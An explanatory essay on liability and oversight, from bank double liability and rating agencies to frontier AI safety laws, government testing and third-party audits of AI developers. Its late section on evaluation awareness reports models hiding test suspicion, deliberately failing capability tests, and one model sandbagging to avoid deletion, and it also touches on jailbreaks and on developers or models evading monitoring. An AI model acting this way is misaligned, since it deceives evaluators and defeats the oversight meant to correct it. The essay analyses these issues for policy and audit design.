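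Anderson and colleagues interpret those withdrawals as depositors disciplining single-liability banks, while Aldunate and colleagues think depositors left because the banks were in worse condition. Both studies found little difference in cash and capital, but this does not settle the matter because a bank can hide a great deal of risk in its loans. Failures are a better measure of hidden risk, and that evidence favours Aldunate and colleagues. Other research on failures is mixed, however. One study of state-level data from 1892 to 1930 found more failures under single liability in normal times and fewer during banking crises.

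Nineteenth-century state laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors provided a different way to study the question. If a banker had $20,000 and his wife brought $10,000 to the marriage, creditors could pursue all $30,000 when the couple had married before the law, but only his $20,000 when they had married afterwards.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses these laws to study New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers married after a law passed borrowed more heavily, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. Managers who married later may have differed in other ways, such as age, but the effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most, as one would expect if liability was the cause.

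### Why double liability ended

States and the federal government abandoned double liability soon after 1933. Thousands of banks had failed, and shareholders received demands for money when many of them were already in financial trouble. Many had played no part in running their bank. Their anger grew into a political movement, and new federal deposit insurance and closer government supervision seemed to make the rule unnecessary.

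Some legal scholars think repealing double liability was a mistake. Aldunate and colleagues' results partly support this view, though the study did not compare double liability with the deposit insurance that replaced it. Double liability probably worked best at small banks with a few owners who knew the business. A shareholder with ten shares in a large bank could do little to make it safer, and if the extra risk deterred wealthy investors, the remaining owners would have had less to lose.

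### Suing auditors and rating agencies

Victims can also sue the auditors who should have found the danger. In the Jensen Farms case, a court would have asked whether a reasonable auditor would have deducted points for the untreated water. Lytton argues for such suits in *Exposing Private Third-Party Food Safety Auditors to Civil Liability for Negligence*, but predicts their effect from a case study of fresh produce and does not measure how auditors changed after being sued.

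Credit rating agencies provide some evidence on the effects of changing liability law. Congress made them easier to sue in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, after they had given top ratings to bad mortgage securities. Before the Act, investors needed evidence that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The Act also let them sue if an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation, and it made agencies easier for the SEC to punish.

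Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, studied corporate bonds rated between 2006 and 2012 and found no sign that ratings became more accurate after the Act. The odds that a bond was rated below investment grade rose by 19%, after allowing for the issuer's condition and the state of the economy. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, which lowered a bond's price by 1.02% on average before the Act and by 0.65% afterwards.

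The likely reason is that agencies faced penalties only for ratings that were too high. An investor who loses money on a highly rated bond may sue, but nobody sues because a company with a poor rating paid its debts. An agency can therefore protect itself by lowering ratings without learning anything more about the companies. An auditor who might be sued for passing an unsafe farm, but never for failing a safe one, would have the same incentive.

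Dimitrov and colleagues also found an increase in false warnings, which are low ratings on bonds that did not default within a year. This is weaker evidence, because most low-rated bonds survive any given year, and more survive when the economy is recovering, as it was after 2010. The Act also applied to all the agencies at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. But the changes were larger in industries where the two biggest agencies had less competition and so more future business to protect, which makes a general change in the economy a less likely explanation.

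Some agencies' staff may also have worked harder. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022) finds that after the Act, agencies waited for more quarters of good financial results before raising a company's rating. The longer wait could reflect better analysis, or only more caution about mistakes that lead to lawsuits.

Another part of the Act would have made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings in the documents companies file when they sell securities. The agencies refused to let companies include their ratings. The market for securities backed by loans froze because its rules required the ratings, and the SEC suspended the provision for those securities. Lytton had worried that auditors facing lawsuits might refuse to inspect the riskiest foods, and the rating agencies did something similar. Auditors and rating agencies can escape liability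 by refusing the work, and the government may have to give way if the market can't operate without them.

### When the threat was strong enough

Depositors protected by double liability had advantages that food victims lack. The bank's records named its owners, and the missing money was easy to count. An official collected it for all the depositors together, so a depositor who had lost $50 didn't have to hire a lawyer.

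A food company is most like those bank owners when it is rich and a genetic match links its product to many seriously ill people. Its incentive to prevent such an outbreak may be strong even though the typical case of food poisoning costs it nothing. That incentive is much weaker for a small farm that sells through distributors, or for a company whose owners could lose little more than the business.

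## Standards that frontier AI developers must now meet

Frontier developers must now meet legal standards, whether or not anyone sues them. California's law has been in force since January 2026, laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. All of them rely heavily on the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves.

### What a safety framework contains

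Anthropic and OpenAI published the first of these documents in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write one.

A hypothetical developer decides that its models might help someone make a biological weapon. It sets a threshold, such as the ability to help people with no training in biology plan laboratory work they could not plan with a search engine, and tests each new model against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer's framework requires filters that block dangerous answers and better protection for the model's weights, which are the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. A senior manager then decides whether these safeguards are good enough to release the model.

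Frontier AI developers choose which dangers to address, what thresholds to set, which tests to run and which safeguards to use. Meat plants also write their own hazard control (HACCP) plans, but food safety rules can set specific limits as well. Washington State, for example, required restaurants to cook hamburgers to 155°F. No American law sets a comparable numerical requirement for frontier AI developers.

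### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework covering ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. They must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and justify the change.

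The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition includes no probability, so it does not specify how small a risk must be before a developer may release a model.

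SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. One topic is the use of outside experts to assess catastrophic risk, and a developer could apparently meet this requirement by truthfully writing that it used none. But a large developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about it, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The law also protects employees responsible for addressing catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

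With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident listed in the law require that harm has already happened. For instance, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law will therefore produce few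 reports of near misses, which would be the most useful data while disasters remain rare.

New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 than the one now in law. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment published by the New York State Senate (2026) replaced that version with text close to that of California's law. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

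New York's final RAISE Act still differs from SB 53 in a few ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe it happened. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, disclose their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can write rules, including new reporting requirements, without further legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) adds that New York exempts universities and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state.

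Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses the same definitions and sets a 72-hour deadline. Large developers must register from January 2027. From January 2028, Illinois will also require them to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure, and test it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. Requiring developers to reduce risk is stricter than requiring them to describe their approach to it, but the Act does not say how much they must reduce it.

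The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A company that signs it must decide in advance how much systemic risk it would accept, explain that choice, and hold back any model that exceeds the limit. The company proposes the limit itself, but it must give its safety framework to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm. Companies must report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

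OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
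| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main documents | Public framework and a report on each model | The same | The same | Framework and model reports for the AI Office; public summaries where needed |
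| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General, with the new office | Attorney General, with the emergency management agency | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
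| Required level of safety | None | None | None | Developer must reduce systemic risk and proposes what is acceptable |

The three states hold developers to their own stated commitments. The EU comes closer to requiring a specific level of safety, because an official can reject the developer's judgement, but it has not set that level in advance.

### What the fines could deter

In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion to lose saved a net $30 million a year by skipping safety tests. Even if it were sure to be fined $1 million, it would still be $29 million ahead. It could be fined only if its framework had promised the tests, because skipping them would otherwise break no American rule. The state laws set a maximum fine for each violation but don't say how to count violations, so a court might find several in one careless release. Testing would be cheaper only if the court found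 more than 30 violations and imposed California's maximum for each.

If the same developer had revenue of $10 billion a year, the EU could fine it up to $300 million. That would deter it if the chance of paying the full fine was above 10%. Because the EU's maximum rises with revenue, it also partly keeps pace with the growing prize in a race, unlike a fixed sum.

The American fines apply only to large developers, although a smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must still publish a short report and disclose incidents. New York Law Journal (2025) called the financial stakes of New York's law modest, and they seem less than modest for companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Bad publicity may cost such a company far more than the fine. Customers would easily understand a finding that a developer broke its own promises, even if the technical dispute behind it was hard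 to follow.

The threat of a fine for breaking its own framework also gives a developer a reason to promise less. A violation is harder to prove when a company has promised "appropriate" testing than when it has committed to a precise test at a precise threshold. German banks had a similar reason to lower their own estimates of risk. The duty to justify changes in public makes it more embarrassing to weaken a framework, but it doesn't prevent a company from writing a vague one at the start.

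### Federal testing and the question of licensing

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The federal government's main policy is the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order directs agencies to create classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The law firm Pillsbury notes that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold.

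Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The order calls this arrangement voluntary and says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes this as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice the whole public lost access until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

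The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because a company that has watched the government force a rival's product off the market will treat a request as an order. The Center is a think tank critical of the administration, but OpenAI's statement supports its account of GPT-5.6. The Center also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Two episodes in one summer are good evidence that the government can control a release, but weaker evidence of a settled system, because nobody knows what would have happened to a company that refused.

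The arrangement has some theoretical support, because GPT-5.6 went through something like the compulsory trial that Guerreiro and colleagues favour. But in their model the regulator judges by expected harm, and outsiders cannot tell what criteria the administration uses. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August and did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. Conner also wrote the Center's analysis, so the two articles are not independent. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework.

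Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test could show attackers what a model can do and let developers train their models to pass. But a developer can't plan its safety spending around a standard it hasn't seen, and rivals can't check whether the government treats them alike. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the order created the parts of a workable system but did not make it mandatory. A statute could meet both objections by making testing compulsory, publishing the criteria as far as security allowed, and letting developers appeal to a court.

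### Why nobody has written a number into the law

The bodies that write technical standards also have no required level of safety that legislators could have adopted. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, requires an organisation to manage AI through policies, risk assessments, internal audits and continual improvement. A company can have an outside body certify that it complies, but the certificate covers its management system and gives no assurance that a particular model is safe.

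The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It too is a guide to process, organised around governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (Washington Examiner, 2026) lists NIST among the agencies with tasks under the June order, so the agency may yet help develop tests.

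Europe's standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline to deliver standards for the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that depended on them, to December 2027 at the latest for some uses. Those standards mostly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than frontier models themselves. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but few standards for catastrophic risk exist yet.

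The difficulty is partly statistical. Suppose a developer sends its model 1,000 requests for help with a weapon and the model refuses every one. If real requests resemble the test requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Out of a million real attempts, up to 3,000 could then succeed. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million test requests without a failure.

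Real attackers look for wording that the testers did not try, so a larger test of the same kind might add little. A failure rate also does not measure the risk of catastrophe, because a dangerous answer may be wrong, or the person who gets it may lack the skill or materials to use it. To turn test results into an expected number of deaths, somebody has to estimate how likely each of these obstacles is to prevent harm, usually with no past cases to learn from.

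The American AI laws use a numerical threshold, based on computing power, only to decide which models they cover. Computing power is easy to count before training begins, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the resulting model is. The Food Safety and Inspection Service had an easier job with chicken because it could count Salmonella directly. California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

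### Whether developers keep their promises

Before these laws, the main American standard was the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House from July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. On the commitment to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. A score based on public evidence can't distinguish them from companies that did nothing, which is an argument for confidential reporting to an official.

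*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%, so developers could improve considerably by copying one another. Almost none of the frameworks stated in numbers how much risk the company would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

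These scores depend on the choice of criteria, and some methods from aviation or nuclear power may not suit AI. They also measure what companies wrote, and the companies' actual practices may be better or worse. The missing limits still matter under the new laws, because nobody can hold a developer to a limit it never stated.

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned what a developer's framework required. In February 2026, as Fortune reported, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving or working against its developer. OpenAI said it had complied, arguing that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were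 meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

The Midas Project could not take that question to court, because only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. If the Attorney General did sue, a judge would have to interpret a framework that the developer wrote and could later rewrite. Ambiguities left in a framework will often favour the developer.

California's first summary of incident reports is due from January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029, all without companies' names. If California's summary lists no incidents, that could mean none occurred, developers failed to notice or report them, or the narrow definition of an incident excluded them. The PCAOB's falling count of audit deficiencies was hard to interpret for much the same reason.

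### Is transparency enough?

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends the states' approach. Bailey argues that lawmakers should first require developers to disclose what they do, because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology. The chicken standard, which most plants had surpassed years before FSIS tightened it, gives this argument some support. A frontier AI rule could become outdated in months, and a poor one might make developers spend money on tests that no longer matter. Published frameworks also let regulators see what developers already do before deciding what to require.

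Transparency worked well in chicken plants because the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) measured the same thing in every plant and buyers could compare the results. AI developers use different thresholds and tests in their safety frameworks, so a customer cannot easily tell which developer is more careful.

Critics who find the laws too weak can point out that they allow a developer to be careless as long as it is open about what it does. None of the three states can block the release of a model for being too dangerous. This is a serious weakness where one release could do irreversible harm. It matters less for problems that build up gradually, since legislators could respond to what they learned from the reports. New York's office can respond faster than a legislature, but its explicit power to add duties covers reporting and publication.

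Others object that the laws cost too much and favour large companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.02% for one earning $25 billion. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the revenue threshold protects most start-ups from these costs. Relative to revenue, the burden is heaviest for a company that has just passed the threshold.

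Several state laws cost more to follow than one. The federal government complained of a "patchwork" of state rules in a December 2025 order that sought to override or penalise such laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). State rules for frontier AI are fairly uniform so far, though. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so one set of documents should serve for both. A company that reports incidents within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline.

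The federal arrangement could favour incumbents more than the state laws do. A delay of a few weeks does much less harm to a company with several successful products than to a challenger with one, and a company with staff in Washington has a better chance of learning what an unpublished framework requires.

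## Audits of frontier AI developers

California and New York make developers publish their safety frameworks, but neither state requires an outsider to check that a company follows its framework. Illinois will require this from 2028. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) explains that outsiders can't simply do this themselves, because researchers and regulators can buy and take apart a car or a medical device but cannot reproduce the largest AI models or the training that produced them.

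### What an auditor would examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go beyond testing a company's newest model and to examine together its models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions about safety. They warn that an audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead people about the company.

A company's public chatbot may be well controlled while its engineers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. The company may loosen a filter the week after an audit. It may protect customer accounts well but store its model weights insecurely, so that a thief could run the model with no safeguards. At least two frontier developers have already lost research secrets to theft.

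Records of computing use can show whether a company has trained a model that it didn't disclose. Decision records and staff interviews show how much auditors can rely on the company's other documents. For example, a release checklist might state that the safety team approved a model, and an interview might reveal that the team had one afternoon to review it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Each level measures how much confidence an audit can give, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

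| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| 2: moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sampled areas; secret training runs |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
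| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

A developer might claim that a new model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, that the safety team approved its release, and that the company has nothing more dangerous in-house.

At level 1, the auditor tests the model with its own hacking tasks, with the safety filters switched off for some of them. It also reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews a few key people. The auditor can then roughly check the first claim, but takes the other two largely on trust.

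At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. It can inspect part of the model's internals, read the records of the release decision and interview staff in several departments. It might discover, for example, that the safety team approved the model only after its release. But it still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it, so it could miss a secret model.

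A level 3 auditor has full access to every model and may examine any decision. The auditor also accounts for the company's computing power over several years, so a large secret training run would leave a gap in the figures. Someone other than the developer must pay the auditor. At level 4, auditors allow for the company having tampered with the monitoring, so several independent teams make surprise inspections, test the chips and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

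When they reviewed practice up to December 2025, only a few very recent assessments had reached level 1. They recommend that level for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment, level 3 perhaps by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027. They call the last two dates uncertain and the cost figures very uncertain.

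The main obstacle to the higher levels is showing that the evidence is complete. An employee can carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an engineer can disable a safety feature in moments. Proving that neither has happened requires constant monitoring, which would expose the company's most valuable secrets to the auditors. Cryptography could let an auditor check a claim without seeing the data behind it, but pilots of confidential testing have so far used only small models that were not in commercial use.

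Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that inspects company auditors. It would be a non-profit that could pay more than a government agency, and government would approve its standards. It would accredit auditors, have a second team repeat some audits, and fine or exclude auditors who did poor work. Several governments would appoint board members, many of them from outside AI and auditing, to keep any one government or industry from capturing it. The PCAOB's recent budget cuts and change of board suggest this precaution is worth taking.

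Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would gain from a large audit market, which is a reason to be careful with its recommendation to expand auditing. Their interest doesn't much affect the credibility of its description of what each level would miss, because that description reflects poorly on the assessments those organisations now provide.

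### What Illinois will require

The Illinois act requires audits of the same class of large developers that California's law covers. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

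Such a developer must hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies. The auditor checks whether the company has published a framework and followed it, issued the required report with each new model, sent the state its summaries of risk from internal use, and avoided misleading statements. The audit does not cover the separate duty to report incidents to the state, although the framework must address how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

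The auditor must be competent and have access to experts in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can make the auditor read them on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The act does not mention testing models or interviewing staff.

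The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the audit's methods. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself, and the act also lets it redact the version that officials can request.

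These rules address crude conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on this year's result may still be lenient to win next year's contract. Illinois sets no limit on how long an auditor can keep a client, and no public body will inspect the audits. In Gujarat, false reports fell by about 80% under a package of reforms that took the choice of auditor away from industrial plants and added random rechecks.

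The standard is a bigger problem because, as in the Jensen Farms audit, a danger it leaves out need not affect the result. The required assessment of internal controls may help, since the auditor must examine who is responsible for safety and whether they have any authority. But the auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough.

The maximum fine for a first failure to have an audit is $1 million, about the price of a level 2 audit. For a company with revenue above $500 million, the embarrassment of having no audit to publish may matter more than the fine. A published finding that the company broke its own framework would also give the Attorney General evidence for a penalty. California's Attorney General would have to find such evidence another way.

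### What outside assessors have done so far

Outside assessment of frontier models was fairly common by 2025, but it was voluntary and mostly shallow. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer, who can send requests to a model and read its answers, though a few had more.

- **Government institutes:** Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release. In some cases they also saw the model's written reasoning or internal documents. They found safety problems that developers fixed before release.
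- **METR and Anthropic:** METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would commit sabotage. It read an unredacted version, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.
- **Outside reviewers and OpenAI:** Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, outside experts saw drafts of its risk assessment and recommended changes.
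- **OpenAI and Anthropic:** The two companies tested each other's models. A rival has the necessary expertise, but it also has an interest in the result.

METR's review of the redactions is a useful precedent because the Illinois act does not require an auditor to say whether the developer redacted too much.

The UK's AI Security Institute has the longest public record. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. One test measured how long the institute's experts took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the experts found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute shares its findings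 with developers, so it may have contributed to the improvement, but nobody has separated its contribution from what developers would have done anyway.

Developers largely controlled these arrangements. They negotiated confidential contracts and could strongly influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessor published. Some of the documents that companies published with new models did not name the evaluators. Assessors who published harsh findings risked losing access to the next model. OpenAI has since published excerpts from its testing agreements, and a group of evaluators has drafted a common standard that requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on results.

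Coverage was also uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI worked with them less consistently. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release, and of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture. Companies often updated a model after an assessment without letting the assessor examine it again.

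Some later work has examined the companies themselves more closely. In October 2026, after a review with unusually deep access, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents.

### Whether enough auditors exist

Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois act describes a profession that does not exist. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. Accountants, however, have detailed standards and a large trained workforce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. The evaluators METR and Apollo Research had 21 to 50 and 15 to 20 staff respectively, and the British institute had more than 100 technical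 staff.

That may still be enough for basic audits, because there are few developers to audit. In an invented but plausible example, ten developers that each needed 12 auditors for four months a year would keep 40 people busy full-time. If each needed 30 auditors permanently, as a level 3 audit might require, they would need 300 in total, or nearly everyone in the field. Brundage and colleagues similarly think that the existing organisations, with help from academics and large professional firms, could probably cover the lower levels but not the higher ones.

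Requiring auditors to be independent makes the shortage worse. Many people who understand frontier models used to work for the companies that build them and still own shares. Other professions treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to independence. An audit firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and there may not be seven available.

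A shortage of auditors can also excuse companies from being audited. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must have outside evaluations only if they can find qualified evaluators. Illinois has no such exception, which increases the demand for auditors but may also attract firms that sell cheap certificates.

Qualified people may also disagree about whom to trust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. Such ties don't make an evaluator's measurements wrong, but an audit is supposed to reassure people who distrust the company, and it can't do that unless they trust the auditor.

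Training more auditors will not solve every problem with audits. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An annual audit may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

### When the model notices the test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a chicken carcass carries the same amount of Salmonella whoever swabs it. The managers of a dirty poultry plant could also clean up before an inspection, but an AI model could change its behaviour for a test without anyone at the company knowing.

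Models have some of the information they would need to behave differently during tests. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download. They trained simple classifiers on its internal activity, and these could separate test prompts from prompts in real use. This shows that the model represents the difference internally, but not that the difference affects its behavior.

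Models do not always disclose that they suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes the British institute's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor had identified 72% and disclosed its suspicion in 11%. An auditor who relied on what the models wrote would have wrongly concluded that test awareness was falling.

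An audit needs to measure how often a model mistakes real use for a test, not only how often it recognizes tests, because a model that classifies every interaction as a test would recognize every test without being able to tell tests from real use. A high recognition rate also doesn't mean that the model behaves well only because it recognizes the test.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects 96% of tests, the auditor will see misbehaviour in 0.4% of them. If it suspects a test just as often in real use, the true rate is also 0.4% and the audit is accurate. But if it suspects a test in only 20% of real cases, the true rate is 8%, twenty times what the auditor found. The auditor cannot tell these cases apart from the test results alone, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it looks until someone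 compares how often the model suspects a test during testing and in real use.

The problem is worst for models that might deceive on purpose. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive and can tell when it is being tested may try to appear harmless until its release, and that more capable models will probably hide the deception better. A model could also deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities. IAPS describes an experiment in which a model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

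Auditors can respond by making tests more realistic, examining the model's internal activity, and comparing test results with records of real use. The last two require much more access than an ordinary customer has. Test awareness is therefore a strong argument for moving beyond level 1, where an auditor mostly sees the model's output.

### Other ways to organise the checking

Paying auditors from a common pool would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues mention a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and payment by insurers or large customers, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence. The money should not be hard to raise. If ten developers each contributed $2 million a year, the pool could pay for a level 2 audit of each, with money left over for rechecks. A pool would achieve less if developers could still choose their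 auditors, but assigning auditors at random requires more than two or three qualified firms.

**Government testing** avoids private payment. Officials can also use secret intelligence about attackers, and a company can't dismiss them for a bad result. But governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries and keep up with new methods, and companies can refuse access where testing is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments will already shape AI through regulation, enforcement and national security policy, so making them mainly responsible for auditing too would concentrate power over AI oversight.

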